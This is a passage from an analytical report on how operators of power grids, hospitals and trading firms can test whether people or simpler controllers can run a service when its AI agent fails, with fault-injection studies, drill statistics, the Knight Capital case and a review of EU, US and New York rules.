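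| Fault injection | How the system responds to errors, delays and false data | Harm if the fault spreads or stays in place | The service stays within its limits, and the agent checks false data before using it |
| Unannounced handover | How fast people notice and understand a problem | Distraction, or a real fault during the test | The slowest crew takes over in time |
| Planned period with the AI off | Staffing gaps, missing information and hidden dependencies | Worse service, or harm, while it lasts | An ordinary shift meets the minimum standard throughout |

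Simulation is the cheapest method, but it covers only what its builders thought to include. For example, Jäger and colleagues tested a wheeled robot that strayed much further from its path in reality than in an idealised simulation.

A replay is good for testing detection but poor for testing control, because the recorded data does not change when the agent acts. If the agent decides to switch a line at 16:33, the recording still shows the flows without that switch.

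In hardware-in-the-loop tests, engineers connect the real controllers and communication links to a simulator that sends them signals in real time. These tests are the natural way to measure the switching delay, which engineers must know to set a safe switching threshold.

An AI in shadow mode receives live data and proposes actions that nobody carries out. This tests the AI but not its fallback. Once the AI is in charge, the operator can test the fallback by running the baseline controller in shadow mode. The record will show whether that controller is still running, has current data and would choose sensible commands, but not how the grid would respond to them.

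Staff should know that an unannounced handover test will come within, say, the next month, but not exactly when. The test should start only when the service has plenty of margin. It also needs a phrase that everyone has agreed means "this is a real fault", and an observer who can end the test at once.

Operators can plan periods without the AI, starting with a quiet hour and building up to a full shift that includes the busiest time. Hospitals already get some practice like this when they take their records system down for an upgrade. But they usually schedule upgrades at night, so the day staff, who would face the heaviest load in an outage, get the least practice.

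### Injecting faults into agents

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a failure to see how the system responds. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) placed a program between agents and their tools to corrupt, delay or drop the tools' replies. They based the mix of faults on problem reports from 1,774 open-source tool servers. About 71 percent of the faults were explicit error messages, 19 percent were wrong or malformed data and 10 percent were delays or silence.

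Two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, attempted 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. Faults cut their average score from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10, yet 88 to 97 percent of the runs still finished, depending on the model and framework. A heartbeat or timeout would have missed most of the damage. The larger model did not retain a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the test could not rule out a modest difference. Almost all the faults that occurred were permanent, so the test provides little evidence about intermittent connections.

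No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs that should have contained one. In 17 of these, the agent gave a plausible answer without using any tool, so there was no tool reply to corrupt. Leaving out all 55 increases the drop in score from 60 to 67 percent. A tester should therefore record whether each fault reached the agent, because a run that avoided the fault by luck should not count as a pass.

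It also matters whether evidence against false data appears before or after the agent uses the affected information. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,191 tests with false data in simulated retail and airline services. In one kind of test, a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation, but the reservation stays the same. The agent can discover this by rereading the reservation. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false data and evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the affected information in 17 runs, and only afterwards in the other 27.

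These two groups need different remedies. In the 17 runs, the agent had the evidence and still went wrong, so a separate program should compare the conflicting records. In the other 27, the surrounding software could have forced an earlier check. On a power grid, for example, the software could read a breaker's actual position after every switching command, before the agent takes its next step. He and colleagues also found that automated log analysis did not reliably identify when an agent first relied on false data, so people may have to check the timing.

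An earlier benchmark, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), measured recovery from faults such as timeouts and rate limits. A simple agent design recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also reflected on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could be chance, and the models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that adding reflection will help an agent recover from faults.

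Developers also need a way to confirm that a repair works. With *AgentCheck* (2026), they reproduce a failure while holding every other tool reply constant, apply a fix and run the agent against the same fault. This is a good test as long as they repeat the run many times, since a language model may behave differently each time.

### A traffic signal without its language model

The model itself can also fail, and some test tools simulate this. AgentChaos, for example, alters the replies from the model's provider (*When Messages Go Wrong*, 2026). In *SIGMA*, Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) simulated the complete loss of a language model that helps control traffic lights at a four-way junction. The model reads messages such as "ambulance approaching from the north and going south" and marks which traffic movements should get priority. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning,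 sets the lights. If the language model is unavailable, this controller keeps running, using only queues and waiting times.

| Runs in which the language model fails | Average wait, emergency vehicles | Average wait, all vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 s | 77.5 s |
| 10% | 28.4 s | 76.8 s |
| 50% | 47.9 s | 76.2 s |
| 100% | 72.4 s | 74.9 s |

Without the language model, ambulances and fire engines waited three times as long, while the average wait for all vehicles fell slightly. An operator who tracked only the overall average would have concluded that the failure did no harm. The fallback was still better for emergency vehicles than older methods. They waited 91 seconds with fixed-time signals and 87 seconds with signals that respond to detected vehicles.

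But the experiment tested only how the system runs without the language model. It assumed that the system always detects the failure and always switches to the fallback. The middle rows for emergency vehicles are weighted averages of the top and bottom rows. At a 10 percent failure rate, for example, 0.9 × 23.5 + 0.1 × 72.4 = 28.4. Each simulated failure also lasted for a whole run, so the model never failed while an ambulance was approaching. A wrong answer, such as priority for the wrong road, would not have triggered the fallback.

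### Exercises that already exist

GridEx, North America's largest grid security exercise, takes place every two years. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025, 48 percent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). The scenario involved cyber and physical threats, and RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) adds that it included drones and a sporting event. The 2023 exercise tested measures for restoring the grid after a severe attack, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. Some of the resulting recommendations concerned keeping voice and data links working, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*. An agent's handover to a dispatcher depends on the same links, because a dispatcher without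 a phone line cannot ask the technician which meter is wrong.

Grid operators also rehearse restoring the grid after a blackout, mostly on simulators. They separately test whether selected power stations can start without outside power. Hospital wards practise working from paper in downtime drills. American exchanges and trading firms send dummy orders from their backup sites once a year, and the Bank of England runs a regular simulation of a major disruption for large financial firms.

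No public account of these exercises appears to describe the loss of an AI system. The closest examples are two tabletop exercises that CISA held in 2024 on security incidents involving AI, the second set in the financial sector. Participants rehearsed how companies and agencies share information, not how to keep a service running without the AI.

The lessons-learned report on the 2025 GridEx also covers improvements for the next exercise, in 2027, according to the American Public Power Association. The organisers could add an AI failure with little extra work. For example, the agents that review outage requests could stop responding on the second morning. In a harder version, they would keep responding but use the previous day's data.

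### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a fallback fails with probability p each time someone needs it. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is below 5 percent, a clean record would be surprising, so the operator can reject that value of p with 95 percent confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for large n,

p ≈ 3 / n

The last column below applies this to a schedule of two full drills a year. *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, Amazon Web Services guidance for companies that run agents, recommends that schedule and a tabletop exercise every quarter.

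| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at two drills a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 6 months |
| 10 | 26% | 5 years |
| 60 | 5% | 30 years |
| 300 | 1% | 150 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 years |

Drills alone cannot show that a fallback is highly reliable. Software can run 3,000 trials of detection and switching overnight, but the trials have to be independent and resemble real incidents. Repeating the same fault 3,000 times may provide little more evidence than running it once. The trials also have to be rerun after any update that could change the result, such as a new version of the agent's model.

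Operators have to accept weaker evidence for the human links and learn more from each drill. A drill can easily reveal a serious weakness, even if it cannot prove that none remain. For example, ten drills have a 97 percent chance of exposing a handover that fails 30 percent of the time.

Most drills are also too predictable. When everyone knows the date, the drill does not test detection. Organisers tend to choose a weekday morning, an experienced crew and a familiar fault, with every other system working. A real failure may come at night, when the one person who knows the procedure is on holiday. Crews may also practise rarely, since six crews sharing two drills a year would each get one every three years.

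MRO's *GridEx VIII New Tools More Players and Options for Every Sized Utility* describes a small version of the GridEx exercise in which utilities choose from ready-made events. This helps a utility with few planners, but it also lets the utility leave out the failure it is least prepared for. Someone outside the utility could instead choose the crew, the hour and the fault at random. Some tests should include a false alarm, and others a second failure, such as a backup that does not start.

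A full drill can also expose unsuitable triggers that seemed reasonable in the plan. AWS suggests switching to manual procedures when an agent's error rate stays above 50 percent for 15 minutes. That may suit an office process, but on the overloaded line the wait would use up all the time available.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its software was conventional, not AI. A technician installing new order-routing code had missed one of Knight's eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on.

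When trading opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started the old function. The function should have stopped once it had filled each order. But years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had never retested the function, so it kept trading.

Staff then tried to go back to the previous version by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This restored the old function on those servers, so their orders began to trigger it too, and the losses grew faster.

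Knight had already missed a chance to detect the problem before the market opened. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, its systems sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the old function, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Going back to the old software did not restore the old conditions at Knight, because the incoming orders had changed. An AI agent could fail in the same way if its operator restored last month's model but kept this month's tools, instructions and data formats. Operators can test for this by installing the previous version on an isolated machine, feeding it today's inputs and checking what it would do. Knight also needed a simpler fallback that did not depend on a correct diagnosis, such as one command that disconnected every server from the exchanges.

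### The case against fallback

Some engineers conclude that rarely used fallbacks are best avoided. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, describes a failure of the company's shopping website in about 2001. Each web server kept a local copy, or cache, of delivery times and was designed to query the main database directly if the cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time and the servers overloaded the database by querying it at once. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the delivery times.

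Gabrielson argues that fallback paths are hard to test, can hide faults for years, and add load just when a system is already under strain. A fallback usually means switching to something worse in the middle of a failure, because engineers would use the alternative all the time if it were as good as the main path. Amazon prefers to make the main path more reliable, or to send data out in advance so that a service can keep working for hours if the source fails. It may also run two paths continuously and choose between their answers at random, which quickly exposes a fault in either.

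This argument is strong for services that deliver information. Two databases can answer the same query side by side, and a website can return an error and let the customer try again. Physical services have fewer options, because two controllers cannot both set the same breaker and a power line keeps heating while the software retries. Their fallback is often a person or a less efficient controller, which nobody would want in charge all the time. AWS accepts that some services need a contingency plan, citing airport staff who write flight details on whiteboards when the display boards fail. Where a fallback is essential, AWS recommends using it in production as often as possible.

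Physical services can follow that advice more closely than most do. Suppose the baseline controller runs each of 100 substations once a week for three hours, at different times. It is then in charge less than 2 percent of the time, so if it is 10 percent less efficient than the AI, the overall loss is about 0.2 percent. The operator gets 5,200 real switches to the baseline a year. If all of them worked and were independent, the failure rate would probably be below 0.06 percent. Amazon's own guidance for agents suggests two drills a year, outside the live service. By this standard, that leaves manual operation as the kind of rarely used path that Gabrielson warns about.

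Frequent manual operation would lose much of the benefit of the AI. An operator could still have staff run one region or one ward at a time by hand for a full shift, and rotate the duty so that every crew takes part.

### Requiring proof before an AI goes live

A stricter proposal would require an operator to prove, before an AI goes live, that people can run the service without it for a set period, such as 72 hours. The operator would have to report how long people took to reach stable manual control, how many errors they made and what share of the staff took part.

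Testing fallback before launch gives the operator a baseline for later tests and requires it to write the manual procedures while the people who know them still work there. But the test is almost certain to succeed if people were running the service by hand the day before. The danger grows later, after the staff have lost practice and the operator has cut jobs or removed equipment. A single test at launch would miss these changes, and a regulator might rely on the result for years.

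One successful trial is also weak evidence of reliability, since it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95 percent. It shows that manual operation was possible with that crew on those days. An operator could choose its best people and a quiet week, so somebody else should choose the staff and the dates.

Seventy-two hours will not suit every service either, because the right length depends on how long it would take to restore or replace the AI. The hospital in Vermont worked without its electronic records for about four weeks, whereas an agent that schedules maintenance might be back within a day. Some tasks, such as adjusting thousands of batteries every few seconds, have never had a manual version. For those, the operator should prove that a simpler automatic controller can hold a safe state until people are ready to take over.

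The proposal is worth adopting if operators have to repeat the test. A sensible rule would require a new test every year and before any job cuts or removal of equipment that would make manual operation harder. The burden of testing is modest compared with that of an AI that nobody can switch off safely, although a hospital would have to build up to the full period in stages to protect its patients. An operator that fails the test could use the AI only for advice until people or a simpler controller can replace it.

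## What rules and official guidance require

No major rule for electricity, finance or hospitals appears to require operators to prove that people can run the service without its AI. The official guidance that comes closest is voluntary. Most binding rules predate AI agents, and an operator could pass many of the drills they require with its agent running throughout.

### The joint guidance on operational technology

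CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote their December 2025 guidance with the NSA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for critical infrastructure owners and operators who add AI to operational technology (OT).

The agencies recommend that operators set thresholds for switching to a non-AI system, for instance when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. They leave each operator to choose its own thresholds, since a safe limit for a water pump doesn't apply to a power line. Every process that uses AI should also have a failsafe mechanism that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should work out how to bypass or replace the AI and add those steps to their existing safety and incident procedures.

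They also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. If an AI changes the control logic itself, a safety threshold or a separate sensor should bring in a person. Their firmest advice is that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. Under this advice, the grid agent could still use a language model to search the maintenance log, but not to decide whether the suspect line is safe to leave in service.

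The guidance recommends testing the AI in stages, starting on dedicated test equipment and moving to realistic set-ups with real hardware before any trial in production. The agencies warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need during an outage. They suggest training, written procedures and keeping people involved in decisions, but they do not ask for a timed trial of manual operation.

The advice on contracts may be the easiest to use. Operators should specify when they can disable a product's AI features and ask whether the product can run without a constant connection to the vendor. A small utility with little bargaining power could at least cite the nine agencies behind this advice.

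The agencies state that all actions under the document are voluntary. They also note that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, so an operator has few standards for certifying a fallback for plant equipment.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties on fallback apply only to systems it classes as high-risk and have not yet taken effect. Most of them fall on the *provider*, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people overseeing the system to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

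That wording is better than simply requiring an off switch, because some ways of stopping are dangerous. But the Act does not specify what counts as a safe state or how long it must last. A stop button that froze the grid agent's last command might appear to comply, even though the line could overload half an hour later.

The rule on robustness is less demanding. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The European Commission's *Article 15* says providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is one option among several. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 75*, a copy of one of the Act's introductory explanatory passages, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that safely interrupt the system when something is abnormal. This suits processes that are safe when stopped but offers little for voltage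 control or ventilation, which must keep running.

The Act also requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them. *Deployers*, the organisations that use these systems, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty includes testing the service with the AI switched off.

These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them six days before that date. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already in service when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly.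 A utility that installs an agent in 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting these duties.

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, and providers still have no agreed test for a safe halt. A provider that follows the EU's official standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

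It is also unclear how many agents the rules will cover. In critical infrastructure, a system is high-risk only if its maker intends it as a *safety component*. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the Commission's draft guidelines as "a narrow gateway", with several conditions that a system must all meet. *Recital 55* describes safety components as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

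On that description, software that disconnects an overheating transformer would probably count. An agent that regulates voltage all day might not, because the grid can't work without it. An opponent in court could argue that it still counts, because the Act's main definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. Until the Commission or a court settles this, the agents with the most control over a service could have the least certain status. Outside infrastructure, the high-risk list includes software that sorts emergency patients by urgency or scores people's credit, but not software that trades shares.

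### Sector rules already in force

Finance, electricity and health care have their own rules, which apply whether or not a service uses AI. All the rules in the table are in force as of December 2026. The three North American grid standards come from NERC, the body that sets reliability rules for the high-voltage grid.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Required test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | A *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders | Continuity arrangements, every year |
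| US market-access rule | Brokers with direct access to a trading venue | Automatic controls that block erroneous orders or those over a credit or capital limit | Yearly review, with certification by the chief executive |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and most other financial firms | Continuity and recovery plans, and exit plans for suppliers that support critical functions | Continuity plans every year, including switches to backup systems |
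| NERC EOP-005, restoration | Mainly transmission operators | A plan for restarting the grid after a blackout | Check of the plan every five years; test of each unit that can start without outside power every three |
| NERC EOP-008, loss of a control centre | Organisations that run the high-voltage grid | Backup control within two hours | Yearly, including two continuous hours on the backup |
| NERC PER-005, training | Mainly the same organisations | Training for each task that affects reliability in real time | Check of each operator's ability, at least once per task |
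| US emergency-preparedness rule | Hospitals in the Medicare and Medicaid programmes | A plan for continuing care in any likely emergency | Usually two exercises a year |
| US health data security rule (HIPAA) | Health providers and insurers with electronic records | Data backups and a plan for working in emergency mode | Expected, but with room for alternatives |

The EU's trading rules cover any algorithm that sets the details of an order with little or no human involvement, so they would cover a trading agent built on a language model. A kill function alone would leave the firm holding whatever the agent had already bought. The rules therefore also require firms to have arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions, and to be able to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market. Few other rules deal so directly with what happens after a system is stopped.

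The American rule applies earlier, by requiring a check on each order before it reaches the exchange. Knight Capital, the first firm penalized under it, paid $12 million. Such controls can stop runaway trading, but they do not specify what should take over from the algorithm.

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, is the most useful of the three for a bank that rents its model from an AI company. If the model supports a critical function, the bank needs a documented and sufficiently tested plan for leaving that supplier. It must also repeat its continuity tests after a substantive change to the systems behind a critical function. A new model version could count as such a change, though the law does not mention models. A bank could meet these requirements by switching to a second AI provider, without finding out whether its staff could do the work.

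Among electricity grid standards, the one on losing a control centre comes closest to requiring a real test of fallback. Once a year, dispatchers must move to the backup centre and run the grid from there for at least two hours, and the operator records how long the transfer took. But if the same AI agent runs at both centres, dispatchers can pass the test without doing any of the agent's work. The standard also requires the two centres to be independent of each other, but this does not clearly rule out both depending on the same outside model provider.

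NERC's training standard requires an operator to check each person's ability to do a task at least once, and again within six months if the task changes. It does not require a new check when skill fades from lack of practice, so a dispatcher who passed in 2024 and has since left every switching plan to an agent would still have a valid record. If the utility decided that planning was now the agent's task, it might stop checking people for it. NERC's standards also mostly leave out local distribution networks, where many of the batteries and small generators that an agent might control are connected.

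American hospitals choose their emergency exercises based on their own assessment of likely emergencies, so a hospital could rehearse a flood one year and a bus crash the next, with every computer working. The data security rule does require a plan for keeping critical processes going while systems are down. But its main purpose is to protect patient records, and it classes testing of the plan as "addressable", so a hospital can use another measure or document why testing would be unreasonable. Neither rule requires hospitals to check whether doctors still find as many polyps, or nurses still catch as many drug errors, when the software is off.

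Many of these gaps exist because the rules define the emergency as the loss of a building, a power supply or a computer system, and were written on the assumption that the people who arrive at the backup site know how to do the job. That assumption was fair when the system displayed information and people made the decisions, but it is weaker when the system has been making the decisions for two years.

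### New York's inventory

New York's regulators do not know where utilities use AI, so their first step is to require reports. In September 2026, the Public Service Commission ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, which made the first reports due in mid-November. Utilities must also disclose their AI policies, procedures and protocols, which the commission will compare with accepted governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Reports will follow twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

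The commission listed "functional brittleness" among its concerns, alongside hallucinations, configuration errors and cyberattacks. Its definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. This will include outage forecasts and software that examines drone pictures of trees, as well as any agent that can operate equipment. A long list of harmless tools could make the few uses that matter hard to spot, so the commission should ask what authority each system has and what replaces it when it fails.

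A utility could complete an inventory and write a good fallback policy without anyone having tried the fallback. But a regulator needs to know which work people no longer do before it can ask for a trial of manual operation. Twice-yearly reports could also reveal AI agents gradually moving from giving advice to taking action, which a single audit would miss.

### Whether to require more

Pendleton and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, want governments and companies to build in resilience now, because changing course may be too expensive or impractical once AI is deep inside a service. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper, *Load-Bearing*, draws its recommendations from established ways of managing risk when critical services adopt new technology. The recommendations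 are for every branch of the US federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies.

The comparison works well for manual fallback. Keeping a hand-operated switch costs a utility little, but restoring one after it has been removed and the crews have left costs much more. Pendleton and colleagues are less convincing when they contrast a bank, where a failed model might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with a utility, where the power might go out. That understates the risk in finance, where Knight suffered heavy losses in 45 minutes of trading.

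Some of the industry also wants action. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration and argues that resilience should be a central aim of American AI security policy. It is mainly concerned with attackers who use AI, rather than the failure of an operator's own agent. The coalition's members include companies that sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in its recommendations. Rules for individual employers would not create the reserve of critical workers that Price proposes.

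*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act already overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the Digital Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo objects to the Act's whole approach to high-risk systems, so the objection would not necessarily apply to a short duty to rehearse a fallback.

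There are more specific reasons for caution. Compliance costs are hardest on small utilities, which might give up a useful forecasting tool to avoid the paperwork. Detailed rules go out of date quickly when the technology changes every few months. Operators may also set themselves easy tests. A grid operator already has to keep its lines within limits, with or without an agent, so a further rule about how it does so may seem redundant.

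That last objection is unpersuasive because operators don't bear the full cost of failure. A utility saves money as soon as it cuts a night shift, while a blackout may be years away and customers will bear most of its cost. Penalties also come only after a failure, when it is too late to retrain staff to handle it.

Regulators could address most of these objections by changing existing tests. Grid dispatchers already spend two hours a year working from a backup, and the standard could require them to do it with the agent disconnected. Regulators could require hospitals to practice losing their AI tools in one of their two yearly exercises. DORA's continuity tests could include an hour in which staff handle urgent payments without any provider's model. The requirement could apply only where an agent acts without approval or where its loss would leave urgent work undone, which would exempt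 a utility that uses only a forecasting tool.
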